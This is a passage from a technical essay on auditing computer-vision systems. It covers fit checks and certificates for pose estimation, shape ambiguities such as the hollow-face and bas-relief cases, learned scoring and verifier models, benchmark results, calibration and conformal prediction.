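Shi and colleagues say they can't derive a formal guarantee from this. Ignoring a tenth of the points also weakens the fit check. If our mug's handle supplied 8% of the points, the check would pass with the estimated handle on the wrong side, even if the real handle were in full view.

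Still, passing was informative. Two neural networks trained each other on the outputs that passed, and eventually 70% of the combined system's outputs on the YCB objects passed. For each of the six objects that the paper reports in detail, at least 97% of the passing poses were correct, meaning their average error was below 5% of the object's diameter. Results were more mixed on T-LESS, a set of industrial parts without texture. For one part, accuracy was 38% over all outputs and 85% among those that passed. For another, it was 43% over all outputs and 79% among those that passed. Shi and colleagues trained the networks on the test images, though without labels, so accuracy on new images could be lower.

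### Scenes outside the model

Neither check tests whether the data came from the model. Sometimes a wrong model gives itself away because nothing in it fits. Talak and colleagues tried versions of C-3PO for a table, a chair, a bottle, a laptop and a skateboard on each other's data, before any self-training. None of the outputs passed the fit check in any of the 20 mismatched pairings. (The check was also hard on the right objects, since only 6% of laptops passed as laptops.)

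A less obvious mismatch would go undetected. Suppose the camera is viewing a child's cup that has the same body as our mug but two handles on opposite sides, and the library contains the mug but not the cup. One handle points towards the camera and the body hides the other. The mug fits every observed point in only one pose, so the solution space is tiny. The system would certify the mug to within 1 cm, even though the hidden handle sticks out 3 cm from the reported surface. The proof fails because the model, and therefore the solution space, doesn't include the two-handled cup.

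A photograph of a scene does the same on a larger scale. If we hold a good print of a desk in front of an ordinary camera, a model that contains only solid objects may fit the image to within the noise. If the print shows the mug's handle and the model fixes the mug's size, only a small range of poses will fit, so the system would certify the position of a mug that isn't there. C-3PO would not make this error, because it uses depth points and a print is flat. A mirror might still cause the error, since a stereo depth camera places a reflected mug behind the glass.

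One could add flat prints to the model. The data would then come from the model, as the premise requires, but the photograph of the desk would have at least two explanations with very different shapes, so the non-degeneracy check would fail. It would also fail for a photograph of a real desk. The letters and fragments in Yuille and Kersten's toy world involve the same trade-off. Adding scenes to a model can only enlarge the solution space, so a more complete model will certify fewer answers. A system that certifies a pose from a single photograph has always ruled out some explanations in advance, and an auditor needs to know which ones.

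### The hollow face

People who look at the inside of a mask often see an ordinary, protruding face. In a single picture where the direction of the light is unknown, a hollow face lit from below can look like a normal face lit from above. If a model allows both shapes, the solution space contains both, and for a mask 8 cm deep they place the tip of the nose 16 cm apart, so the non-degeneracy check fails. If the model allows only normal faces, the check can pass, and the system will then certify the wrong shape for a mask.

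Two eyes give people more data, because the small differences between their images fit a hollow mask and not a normal face, at least at close range. But the illusion persists with both eyes open if the mask is far enough away, as Koessler and Hill (2015) explain in *Pinhole Viewing Strengthens the Hollow-Face Illusion*. At close distances, people see the mask as hollow even with one eye. Koessler and Hill suspected that focus was providing the evidence in the one-eyed case. They had people look through pinholes, which remove most focus blur, and the illusion became stronger.

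In *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012) tracked the eyes of people looking at the nose of a virtual mask. The eyes turned inwards or outwards according to where the nose seemed to be, but only about half as far for hollow masks as for normal ones. The perceived shape mostly overrode the evidence from the two eyes, but not completely.

What people see in that case doesn't fit their data. A machine that reported a normal face from the same pair of images would fail the check for observable correctness, if its cameras were precise enough for the distance. The illusion with two eyes is therefore a good argument for checking the fit, though the same illusion in a single picture shows why a good fit isn't enough.

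Researchers disagree about which prior causes the hollow-face illusion. According to *The turn of the dice*, the psychologist Richard Gregory held that a lifetime of seeing normal faces makes a hollow one seem very improbable, and upright hollow faces do fool people more often than upside-down ones. Others point out that hollow moulds of most objects also appear to stick out, which suggests a general preference for convex shapes.

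### The bas-relief ambiguity

Sculptors have long known that a shallow carving can look fully three-dimensional from the front. Belhumeur, Kriegman and Yuille, in *The Bas-Relief Ambiguity*, showed that this holds exactly for matte surfaces viewed from far away. If z = f(x, y) is the depth of the surface at each point of the image, the new surface is

z′ = λ f(x, y) + μx + νy

where λ flattens or stretches the surface, and μ and ν tilt it. For every position of the lights on the original surface, there is a position on the new one that produces an identical image, shadows included, once one also adjusts how light or dark the surface is at each point. Taking more photographs from the same spot under different unknown lights doesn't help, because the new surface can reproduce all of them.

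This ambiguity is worse than that of the hollow face, which had only two candidates. If λ could be anything from 0.5 to 2, a nose estimated to stand out 3 cm from the face could actually stand out anywhere from 1.5 to 6 cm, and every value would leave the same residuals. Without any limit on λ, the solution space has no finite diameter, so a good fit cannot certify an answer to within any tolerance, however large.

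A small movement of the head doesn't settle which shape is correct either. If a surface turns slowly about a vertical axis at speed ω, a point at depth z moves sideways across the image at speed ωz (ignoring motion common to all depths). Multiplying all depths by λ and dividing ω by λ leaves every speed unchanged. Belhumeur and colleagues produced nearly identical pictures by turning a scanned head by 5 degrees, a flattened version by 7 and a stretched version by 3.5.

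Knowledge about the world can resolve the ambiguity. *On the well-posedness of uncalibrated photometric stereo under general lighting* (2019) explains that a prior on the lights, the surface's shape or its albedo (how much light it reflects) is enough to estimate λ, μ and ν. For faces, some researchers have relied on the two sides being roughly symmetrical. As with the prints, the answer then depends on how well the assumption holds, so a lopsided face would come out wrong.

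### Strokes that match no better than chance

In these examples, we can say exactly which other scenes fit. This is much harder for a complicated model, and a recent experiment shows how easy it is to draw the wrong conclusion. Liu, Han and Liu (2026), in *TBR*, wrote a program that reconstructs marbled paper as a sequence of 2,000 paint strokes. Each stroke adds paint and pushes aside the paint from earlier strokes.

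To test whether the program recovers the true strokes, Liu and colleagues generated 12 images from random stroke sequences, so the data certainly came from the model, and ran the program on the images alone. They compared only strokes that covered at least 50 pixels of the final image, about 1,030 of the 2,000 in each true sequence. They paired recovered strokes with true ones to minimize the total distance between their midpoints. As a baseline, they paired the true strokes in the same way with strokes recovered from a different image.

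The median distance between paired strokes was 0.0168 of the canvas width for the right image and 0.0170 for the wrong one. In both cases, 32% of the pairs were closer together than the radius of the true stroke. These distances are small because the canvas has over a thousand strokes, so there is nearly always one close by. By this measure, the recovered strokes matched the true ones no better than strokes from an unrelated picture did.

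The recovered sequences didn't reproduce the target images, so the experiment can't show how many different sequences produce the same image. The error of the recovered sequences was only 2.27 times smaller than that of a canvas painted in the best single colour, even though a sequence with no error existed for every target. Liu and colleagues say that the experiment doesn't establish that the strokes are impossible to identify. The comparison also used only position, and a measure that included colour, length or order might have shown some correspondence.

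Finding two very different scenes that both fit proves that the solution space is large. An auditor can look for a second scene by starting a search from the reported one and rewarding the search for moving away while keeping the fit. For our mug, such a search would soon turn the handle. If the search finds nothing, the solution space may be small, or the search may be poor. Proving that the space is small would require showing that no scene beyond the tolerance fits, for instance by computing bounds on the rendered image for whole ranges of poses at once.

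### More views, motion and the whole posterior

Taking another view can reduce ambiguity. If the scene hasn't changed and we know where both cameras were, a scene must fit both views to stay in the solution space, so the second view can shrink that space but never enlarge it. A second camera that can see part of the hidden arc around our mug will either show the handle or rule out a handle in that part. (C-3PO's fit check ignores empty space, so it could use the second view only if the handle were visible.) More views also make it easier to detect a wrong model. The child's cup shows its second handle from behind, and the print of the desk looks like a thin line from the side.

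If we don't know exactly where the cameras were, their positions become part of the unknown scene, and some of the benefit disappears. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) shows that several viewpoints from ordinary perspective cameras remove the ambiguity between lighting and shape. A projective ambiguity remains, in which a distorted scene and a matching set of distorted cameras produce the same images as the originals.

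Even when two views determine the shape in theory, a tiny error can badly distort the reconstruction. *Depth Sensing Beyond LiDAR Range* (2020) describes a simulation with two cameras two units apart, facing a smooth bump between 300 and 600 units away. Given 1,500 perfectly matched points, the software recovered almost everything about the cameras correctly, but it got one rotation wrong by 0.207 degrees, and this severely distorted the reconstructed surface. The directions from the two cameras to a point differ by about 0.38 degrees at 300 units and 0.19 degrees at 600, so the rotation error was slightly larger than the change in this angle between the nearest and furthest points.

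Motion helps in the same way as extra views, with the same weakness. Belhumeur and colleagues note that two perspective images can be enough to determine the shape of a rigid object, but that the estimate becomes sensitive to noise when the movement is very small. The hollow-face illusion persists even when the mask rotates. *What does 2D geometric information really tell us about 3D face shape?* (2017) describes how people see the mask as a normal face rotating the other way. They keep their estimate of the shape by changing their estimate of the motion.

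When no further view is available, a system can report the whole posterior instead of a single scene. For the mug, it would report the position of the body and a 120-degree arc in which the handle lies. If the prior treats all directions alike, the handle has a one-in-twelve probability of being in any given 10 degrees of that arc. This is more useful than a failed certificate, and nobody has to fix ζ or the distance beforehand. A robot that only has to avoid the mug and one that has to grasp the handle can each use the same posterior to work out whether it is good enough for their task.

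But the search then has to find every part of the posterior, and the child's cup still gets a probability of zero because the model doesn't contain it. Where several scenes fit equally well, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior, as with the mugs of different sizes. A system whose prior strongly favours normal faces would assign a high probability to a normal face in any single picture like that of the hollow mask. That may be justified on a city street, but in a shop that sells masks the probability would be just as high and the system would often be wrong. The check for non-degeneracy, by contrast, would fail in both places.

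## When parts of the loop are learned

C-3PO's guarantee doesn't depend on the neural network that estimates its keypoints, so a bad network would lead to fewer certificates, not less reliable ones. In many newer systems, the check itself depends on a network. The network may score the match, supply the shapes, turn video into the data the model must explain, or write the scene and then evaluate the result. Its role determines what an auditor can still inspect.

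### A score that compares embeddings

3DP3's likelihood ignores colour, so the system can't tell the front of a cereal box from the back. Comparing colours pixel by pixel would help, but a rendering rarely reproduces the lighting of a real photograph. *3D Neural Embedding Likelihood* (Zhou, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2023) instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Its system, 3DNEL, uses one neural network to calculate an embedding q for each pixel of the photograph and another to calculate an embedding g(x) for each point x on an object's surface. Training makes the dot product q · g(x) large if the pixel shows that point and small if it doesn't. Both networks come from SurfEMB, an earlier pose estimator, whose developers trained them only on synthetic images.

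In the notation used for 3DP3, the score of a scene is

∏ᵢ [ C / B + ((1 − C) / M) × Σⱼ P(xⱼ | qᵢ) × 1(|yᵢ − zⱼ| ≤ r) / (4πr³/3) ]

The new term, P(xⱼ | qᵢ), is the probability that pixel i shows xⱼ, the point on the object's surface that the renderer has drawn at zⱼ. It is proportional to exp(qᵢ · g(xⱼ)). Suppose a pixel shows the logo on the front of a cereal box, and its dot product with that part of the surface is 8. If the box were turned round, a patch on the back would be in the same place, with a dot product of, say, 3. The term is therefore e⁵, or about 150, times as large for the front as for the back, even though the depth is the same.

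An auditor can still read the depth part of the score in centimetres. They can also map the embedding term to see which pixels match badly, but the map won't show why. A dot product of 8 has no unit, and there is no measured noise level to compare it with.

The score isn't quite a likelihood either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that its terms don't form a properly normalised probability, because each pixel's embedding depends on the whole photograph. Ranking scenes by this score assumes that the missing normalising constant is the same for all of them. The formula also gives no way to generate a colour photograph from a scene. Posterior predictive checks and simulation-based calibration need simulated data, so they could test the depth part at most.

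The main test used YCB-Video. The measure was average recall, which combines three kinds of pose error over a range of thresholds.

| System | Average recall |
|---|---|
| GDRNPP | 90.6% |
| 3DNEL | 84.85% |
| 3DNEL's search, started from SurfEMB's poses | 82.73% |
| SurfEMB | 80.00% |
| 3DNEL without a separate object detector | 72.08% |
| 3DNEL without the embedding term | 61.57% |
| 3DNEL without the depth term | 50.85% |

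3DNEL and SurfEMB share the same trained networks, so the 4.85-point difference between them comes from how they use those networks. More than half of the difference remains when 3DNEL's search starts from SurfEMB's own poses, which suggests that scoring whole scenes accounts for much of the benefit. SurfEMB handles each object separately, and in one image it put two similar clamps in the same place. 3DNEL would give that scene a low score because it leaves the other clamp's points unexplained. 3DNEL also made fewer than half as many very large errors. But SurfEMB did better on three of the 12 test videos, and GDRNPP, a heavily tuned discriminative system from about the same time, outperformed both overall.

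3DNEL took about a second per object on one graphics processor. It also outscored SurfEMB on two other datasets, by 2.7 and 0.7 points. Zhou and colleagues had chosen its settings from results on a few real training images, and changed only the image resolution for one of the new datasets.

They also tested 3DNEL on objects that disappear from view, using a particle filter. The filter keeps many candidate scenes, or particles, moves the objects in each slightly at random for every new frame, and copies the particles that score well. In a YCB-Video clip, 200 particles kept track of a tomato can while a narrow object hid it completely. In a synthetic video, a sugar box slid behind a cracker box and stayed hidden for longer. With 400 particles, the estimated positions spread out behind the cracker box and came together again when the sugar box reappeared. With only 50, the system lost the sugar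 box. Plotting the particles shows the range of positions the box could have, according to the system. The two videos illustrate how the method behaves, but they don't show how often it works.

A less visible problem is that the same embeddings both propose and score poses, so errors in the proposals may carry over into the scores. If SurfEMB's networks confuse the front of the cereal box with the back, 3DNEL will probably propose the wrong pose and then give it a high score. Depth, the only independent evidence, can't distinguish the front from the back.

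### Cars from a generator

3DP3 stored each object as a grid of voxels that anyone can look through. Nobody could do this for every car on the road. In *Inverse Neural Rendering for Explainable Multi-Object Tracking* (Ost, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024), the object library is itself a network. GET3D, a generator trained on synthetic 3D models, turns one list of numbers into a shape and another into a texture, and together these make a car. The tracker that uses it works like this:

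1. A separate trained detector puts a box around each car in the camera image.
2. The system places the same default car in each box and renders it.
3. It follows the gradient to adjust the car's colour, then its pose, and then its shape and size.
4. It matches cars between frames by their positions, the overlap of their boxes and the similarity of their lists of numbers.

The networks in the loop never trained on nuScenes, the driving dataset used for the main test, but the tracker's matching rules were tuned on that dataset. The usual measure on nuScenes is AMOTA, an average accuracy that penalises missed cars, false detections and swapped identities, with a perfect score of one. The journal version, *Towards generalizable and interpretable three-dimensional tracking with inverse neural rendering* (Ost, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), gives two figures for cars, 0.402 in its main table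 and 0.413 in its text. The supplement attributes the higher figure to the matching settings that worked best on nuScenes validation data.

| Tracker | Trained on nuScenes | AMOTA, cars | Recall, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTrack | Yes | 0.692 | 0.760 |
| Inverse rendering, best settings | No | 0.413 | 0.536 |
| Inverse rendering, main table | No | 0.402 | 0.521 |
| AB3DMOT | No | 0.387 | 0.506 |
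| CenterTrack | Yes | 0.202 | 0.313 |
| QD-3DT, trained on Waymo data | No | 0.000 | 0.226 |

AB3DMOT is the closest comparison, because it uses the same detector and tracks boxes without rendering. Rendering therefore added only 0.015 to 0.026, and for motorcycles AB3DMOT was slightly ahead, at 0.254 against 0.244. QTrack did far better than either method, although part of its lead may come from its own detector. The last row shows how badly a learned tracker can do on a new dataset. This is the strongest argument for the rendering approach in these results, but AB3DMOT also avoids that failure, without rendering.

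The loss that guides the search has three parts. One compares pixels, another compares the internal activations of a pretrained network, and a third penalizes unusual cars. On a small and deliberately difficult set of scenes, AMOTA was 0.112 with all three parts, 0.103 without the penalty on unusual cars, and 0.100 with only the activation comparison. The pixel comparison is the easiest part for a person to interpret, but it produced no result on its own because the search fitted the cars to the background and kept enlarging them until the program ran out of memory.

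The loss also counts only the pixels that a rendered car covers. If the detector misses a car, nothing is rendered there and the loss doesn't change, even though a person comparing the rendering with the photograph would notice the missing car.

The third part is a short formula, so a reader can check it. With the published settings, it is the length of

0.7z + 0.3z̄

where z is a car's list of numbers and z̄ is the average list. Ost and colleagues describe the term as keeping cars close to the average. As printed, however, it is smallest when z is about −0.43z̄, on the opposite side of zero. This may be a misprint, and the published code would settle it. A fault of the same kind inside GET3D would be much harder to find, since the generator has no line that states which cars it can produce. An auditor can sample thousands of cars from it but can't list them all.

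Looking at the rendered cars did explain several failures. In one scene, the system matched a blue car to the wrong car in another frame, and the rendering showed that a shadow had changed its apparent colour. The supplement to *Towards generalizable and interpretable three-dimensional tracking with inverse neural rendering* shows more cases, in which a white car in a truck's shadow came out dark, clouds reflected in a red car's bonnet became white spots in its paint, and a predicted car that partly overlapped the road turned grey like the asphalt. These errors have related causes, since the renderer doesn't model shadows or reflections and the texture can change to compensate.

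This is the overtuning that weakens posterior predictive checks. Because the red car's texture has absorbed the clouds, the rendered car can match the photograph closely, and a residual map could show no problem. A person can still catch the error by looking at the rendering, because they know that cars don't usually have white spots, which the fit score doesn't take into account.

The search is slow. Each step takes about 0.3 seconds per frame, so the five steps that were enough in one example take around 1.5 seconds. Ost and colleagues compare their setting to labelling recorded data offline, where speed matters less.

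### Motion and depth from networks

Even if a person has written the whole generative model, networks may have produced the data that it explains. GenMatter, by Li and colleagues, groups moving points into small blobs called particles, and groups particles into clusters that move together. Each cluster has a rigid motion. If a cluster with centre μ moves by t and rotates by R, a particle at position p should have velocity

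v = t + (R − I)(p − μ)

plus some noise, which lets soft objects bend. Inference works out which points belong to which particle, which particles belong to which cluster, and how each cluster moves. The points themselves come from estimates of depth and of optical flow, which is the movement of each pixel between frames.

In the first of three tests, GenMatter used no pretrained networks and took its motion estimates from a simple geometric fit. The stimuli were 27 short videos of dots, some moving with an object or the background and others flickering at random. For each of nine videos, the 150 participants said whether two marked dots belonged to the same object. GenMatter's answers agreed well with theirs (r² = 0.86), but the r² fell to 0.35 or 0.41 when Li and colleagues removed the clusters. FlowSAM, a network that segments video by optical flow, had an r² of 0.04. GenMatter also shared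 some human errors, which makes it a better model of human vision but not a more accurate detector. When an object slid slowly over its background, 84% of people and 88% of GenMatter's runs wrongly put the two dots on the same object.

The second test used 140 videos of rotating objects whose texture matched the background, so a single frame revealed almost nothing. GenMatter classified 94% of pixels correctly, compared with 87% for FlowSAM and 33% for SegAnyMo, another video segmentation system. This time, pretrained networks supplied the flow and the depth. The camouflage sometimes made the depth estimates unreliable, but removing them still lowered GenMatter's accuracy to 89%.

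The third test used ordinary videos of moving people, animals and objects. GenMatter scored 0.79 on a measure of how well its particles stayed on the right object, against 0.78 for CoTracker3, a trained point tracker, a difference well within the margin of error. Without depth, GenMatter's score dropped to 0.69. Li and colleagues emphasise that the system had no training for this task, but in this test it used four pretrained networks, including one that outlined objects in the first frame, so the comparison is between two ways of using learned components.

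An auditor can inspect GenMatter's particles, clusters and motions, and see which points they fail to explain. But this can't reveal errors in the estimated flow and depth. The auditor can test the flow separately by moving each pixel of one frame along its estimated path and comparing the result with the next frame. This works poorly on plain surfaces, where many motions give the same picture. Depth is harder to test because catching an error that looks plausible from one viewpoint may require moving the camera or measuring real distances.

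### Scenes written by a vision-language model

VIGA, Yin and colleagues' system for writing, rendering and revising Blender code, uses a vision-language model, which takes both text and images as input. The model starts each round by making a plan from the target image and its recent attempts. After Blender renders the new program, the model moves the virtual camera around, compares the resulting views with the target, and writes down what to fix.

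In one example, the model tried placing a basketball at heights of 0.7 and 0.8. At one height the ball cut into a table, and the other was also wrong. With both attempts in its record, the model chose 0.75. VIGA keeps only the last few attempts to save computation, and the latest program already contains the successful edits.

VIGA doesn't compute a likelihood. The same model that writes the scene also identifies its errors and determines when to stop. Yin and colleagues tested the system on BlenderBench, their own set of 27 tasks that involve adjusting a camera, editing a scene from a fixed view, or both. They measured the results with a pixel loss, a loss based on the image network CLIP, and a score from a vision-language model. The table gives some of the results with GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. BlenderAlchemy is an earlier system with a similar loop but no memory.

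| System | Candidates per step | Camera task: pixel loss | Camera task: model's score | Combined task: pixel loss | Combined task: model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | – | 48.16 | 0.58 | 30.14 | 0.25 |
| BlenderAlchemy | 1 | 10.62 | 1.75 | 19.60 | 0.67 |
| VIGA | 1 | 8.56 | 1.44 | 14.51 | 1.53 |
| BlenderAlchemy | 4 | 14.50 | 1.75 | 20.62 | 0.56 |
| VIGA | 4 | 5.47 | 3.25 | 12.62 | 1.61 |

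Rendering and revising clearly helps, but different measures don't always favor the same system. With one candidate per step, VIGA had the lower pixel loss on the camera task, while BlenderAlchemy had the higher score from the model.

The average improvement over a single attempt was 124.70% across the models and settings tested. For GPT-4o with four candidates, it was 159%, which matches the average of the percentage changes in nine measurements. Two of the nine, both scores from a vision-language model, account for about 70% of the total. Both scores started close to zero, so small absolute gains became increases of several hundred per cent, whereas a loss can't fall by more than 100%. The six losses fell by 65% on average, which is still a large improvement.

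On BlenderGym, a benchmark of single edits, the average improvement was 35.32%. On SlideBench, where systems write presentation slides, it was 117.17%, almost entirely because of one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whose score rose from 6.0 to 32.8. The other three models improved by between 2.5% and 18.1%.

*Thinking in Blender* presents SEIG, a system that works in stages. It first lists the objects and makes four rough versions of the scene, and a selector keeps one. It then refines the shapes, materials, arrangement and lighting, in that order. At each stage, one copy of Claude Opus 4.7 edits the scene, and another, the verifier, compares the rendering with the photograph and returns a checklist of faults. The verifier must approve any attempt that fixes everything on the list. If the rounds run out first (there are five for shapes and two for lighting, for example), the verifier picks the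 best attempt so far and the system moves on, so a finished scene may have failed some of its checks.

On two small sets of images, SEIG beat two versions of VIGA that used the same model on five of six measures. One of those measures is PSNR, which expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels. If brightness runs from zero to one, the root-mean-square residual is

10^(−PSNR / 20)

SEIG averaged 13.58 decibels on the first set, which corresponds to a residual of about 0.21, or a fifth of the range from black to white. If the camera's noise were 1% of that range, the squared standardised residuals would average about 440, compared with one for a true scene, so an ordinary pixel likelihood would reject the reconstruction. By contrast, the similarity of its CLIP embeddings was 0.88 out of 1.

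Neither number is right for every purpose. Someone who wants an editable room with the right furniture won't mind if the wallpaper is a shade too dark. But an auditor needs to know what kind of match the verifier was checking for and how strict it was. A likelihood fixes both in advance and gives the same value every time for the same scene and image. A model's verdict may vary with the wording of the prompt or between runs, and it can't be multiplied by a prior to get a posterior. The model that writes the scene and the one that checks it may also share mistakes, as in 3DNEL. If Claude misreads a dark patch as a hole when it writes the scene, another copy of Claude may well make the same mistake when it checks.

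SEIG ran into the same kind of ambiguity as the mug with the hidden handle. One picture showed a basket with most of its contents hidden. SEIG filled it with round loaves, which fitted the visible outline, but the basket held bread sticks.

Still, the output is a Blender file with named objects, so an auditor can ignore the model's approval, render the scene and compute a likelihood using a measured noise level. The PSNR figures suggest that most current scenes would fail this test if it required a match to within camera noise.

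### Current standings in pose estimation

BOP, the Benchmark for 6D Object Pose Estimation, is the most widely used comparison of pose estimators. "6D" refers to the six numbers that describe a pose. Two of the best-known systems on it, MegaPose and FoundationPose, can handle objects that were not in their training data if given a 3D model. Both render a candidate pose and use a learned network to compare the rendering with the image. MegaPose uses networks trained on synthetic images to predict how the pose should change. FoundationPose generates starting poses, refines them with one network and ranks the results with another.

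Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) improved the refinement step in *WAPR*. FoundationPose's refiner corrects rotations by at most 22.5 degrees, so it needs a starting pose close to the true one. Wang and colleagues trained their refiner on errors of up to 90 degrees, so it can start from as few as 12 poses. The fast version refines all 12 twice, keeps the best four and refines those three more times. FoundationPose's scoring network then selects the final pose. The table shows average recall over BOP's seven core datasets, with WAPR using colour and depth images.

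| Method | Average recall | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| MegaPose | 62.8% | 142 |
| FoundationPose | 73.4% | 29 |
| FreeZeV2 | 83.3% | 22 |
| WAPR, fast version | 80.6% | 0.7 |
| WAPR, no time limit | 84.5% | 51 |

The systems first found the objects with different software, which affects the results. With the same object finder as MegaPose, WAPR scored 82.4%. *Accurate and efficient zero-shot 6D pose estimation with frozen foundation models* (2025) describes FreeZeV2, a different kind of system that matches features from pretrained networks, aligns the points in 3D, and then scores each pose by both geometry and features, much as 3DNEL does. FreeZeV2 won the overall award for unseen objects in the 2024 BOP Challenge.

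More starting poses make WAPR more accurate, but with diminishing returns. On a dataset of cluttered bins, its average precision was 56.9% with 4 starting poses, 70.1% with 12 and 72.1% with 60. The gain from 12 to 60 means that the search with 12 missed some better answers.

In strict direct regression, a network maps the image straight to the six numbers. The fast systems near the top of the latest standings instead predict where known points on the object appear in the image, then use a geometric calculation called Perspective-n-Point to find the pose that would put them there. *DOPER* (Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay, 2026) describes a system of this type and compares it with others on recent BOP tests. The comparison uses average precision, which also penalises false detections.

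| Method | Objects seen in training | Input | HOPEv2 (household items) | T-LESS (industrial parts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundationPose, with a newer object finder | No | Colour and depth | 66.8% in 478 s | – |
| FRTPose-WAPR | No | Colour and depth | – | 83.1% in 557 s |
| HccePose | Yes | Colour | 56.6%, time not given | 87.3% in 0.1 s |
| DOPER, adapted to real images | Yes | Colour | 62.3% in 1.1 s | 81.4% in 0.8 s |
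| DOPER, adapted, with depth correction | Yes | Colour and depth | 74.1% in 1.2 s | 86.4% in 0.9 s |

For known objects, the keypoint methods are therefore at least as accurate as the slow render-and-compare systems, and hundreds of times faster. But the comparison favours them, because DOPER trains a separate network for each object, 28 of them for HOPEv2, while FoundationPose needs only a 3D model of a new object. The times also come from different machines. The fast version of WAPR shows that rendering no longer has to take minutes, so most of the remaining difference in speed may be due to the number of candidates and object finders that the slowest entries use.

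Neither approach gives an auditor a likelihood to inspect. Zhou and colleagues classify render-and-compare systems such as MegaPose as discriminative, because a network takes in the rendering and the image and returns a correction without modelling how the image arose. The refining network only proposes poses, so its mistakes matter less than those of the scoring network, which selects the pose the system reports. Why the scoring network ranks one pose above another is as hard to explain as a classifier's label. An auditor can still render the chosen pose and the runners-up and score them again with a likelihood like 3DP3's.

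The keypoint methods have their own residual, reprojection error, which is the distance in pixels between the keypoints the network found and where the estimated pose would put them. A large error is a useful warning, but a small one shows only that the pose agrees with the network's keypoints. If the network consistently labels the corners of a box as though the box were turned round, the calculation will find the turned pose with almost no error. For this reason, Hadfield and colleagues kept such keypoints out of the labels when they adapted DOPER to unlabelled single images.

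## What can be checked in a trained classifier or detector

A keypoint network such as DOPER yields a pose, which anyone with a 3D model of the object can render, but most trained vision networks return only a label, sometimes with a box around the object. Researchers have developed many ways to check these networks. Several of these methods need no model of how images are formed, so a badly written model can't undermine the check.

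### Accuracy on new images

The simplest check is to run the network on labelled images not used in its training and count the mistakes. If it labels 9,500 of 10,000 such images correctly, its true accuracy is between about 94.6% and 95.4%, with 95% confidence, regardless of how the network works internally. This test also compares answers with the truth, whereas a residual only measures how well they fit the image. C-3PO's wrong poses for the caps had all passed its fit check, and only a comparison with the true poses exposed them.

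The calculation assumes that the test images come from the same source as the images the network will later classify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that classifies 96.45% of German traffic signs correctly. Its accuracy was 88.17% on Belgian signs and 81.50% on Chinese signs, even though those tests included only kinds of sign that also appear in the German set.

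An average also doesn't show which answers are wrong. For that, the network needs a useful measure of confidence for each image.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. One sorts N test images into bins by confidence and calculates

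ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of images in bin b, and the other two terms are averages over that bin.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, for six networks on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. One of the newer networks, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094. Older networks were known for overconfidence, but ConvNeXt was underconfident. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

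A method called temperature scaling fixes most of this with a single number T. If z_k is the network's raw score for label k, the corrected probability is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T below one makes the network more confident and a T above one makes it less so. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Fitting T on labelled images reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016.

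Temperature scaling can make calibration worse on unfamiliar images. Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs with artificial noise, blur and similar damage at five levels of severity. For a network called EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth. Damage tends to raise a network's confidence relative to its accuracy, which partly cancels the original underconfidence. Once temperature scaling has corrected the underconfidence, nothing offsets that rise. In a test on satellite images with heavy cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it, which leaves the confidence off by about 40 percentage points, too far to be useful.

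A poor classifier can still be well calibrated. For example, one that ignores the image and gives each label a probability equal to its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a search that returned random scenes from the prior could pass the original rank test.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right label. For 90% coverage, it can work like this:

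1. Take 999 labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. Give each image a score, such as one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, q.
4. For a new image, return every label with a score of at most q.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For an ambiguous photograph, the set might be "mug, bowl".

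*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the general rule. With n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, one takes the score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

which is 900 for n = 999 and α = 0.1. The proof uses the same idea as the flat rank histogram. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. In 900 of those places it is no larger than q, so the set contains the true label. Nothing in this argument depends on the quality of the network. A network with random weights would also get 90% coverage, though its sets would be uselessly large.

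The argument requires the 1,000 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of this assumption "all too common".

Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 999 images, the true coverage is usually between 88% and 92%. The 90% is also an average over images, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it doesn't imply the same coverage for subgroups. If 95% of a car's images are taken in daytime, 93% coverage by day and 33% by night still average 90%. For the same reason, a change in how common each label is can break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this by resampling a test set without altering the images.

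New labelled data can restore the guarantee. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) applies the method to predicted paths of pedestrians and vehicles. Recalibrating on half of the data from each new scene gave average coverage of 90.9%. Calibrating on slow traffic and testing on fast traffic gave 99.8%. The predicted regions in that test were much larger than necessary, because fast traffic happened to be easier to predict, though the paper presents the result as a success. Calibrating on fast traffic and testing on slow traffic would probably have given coverage below 90%.

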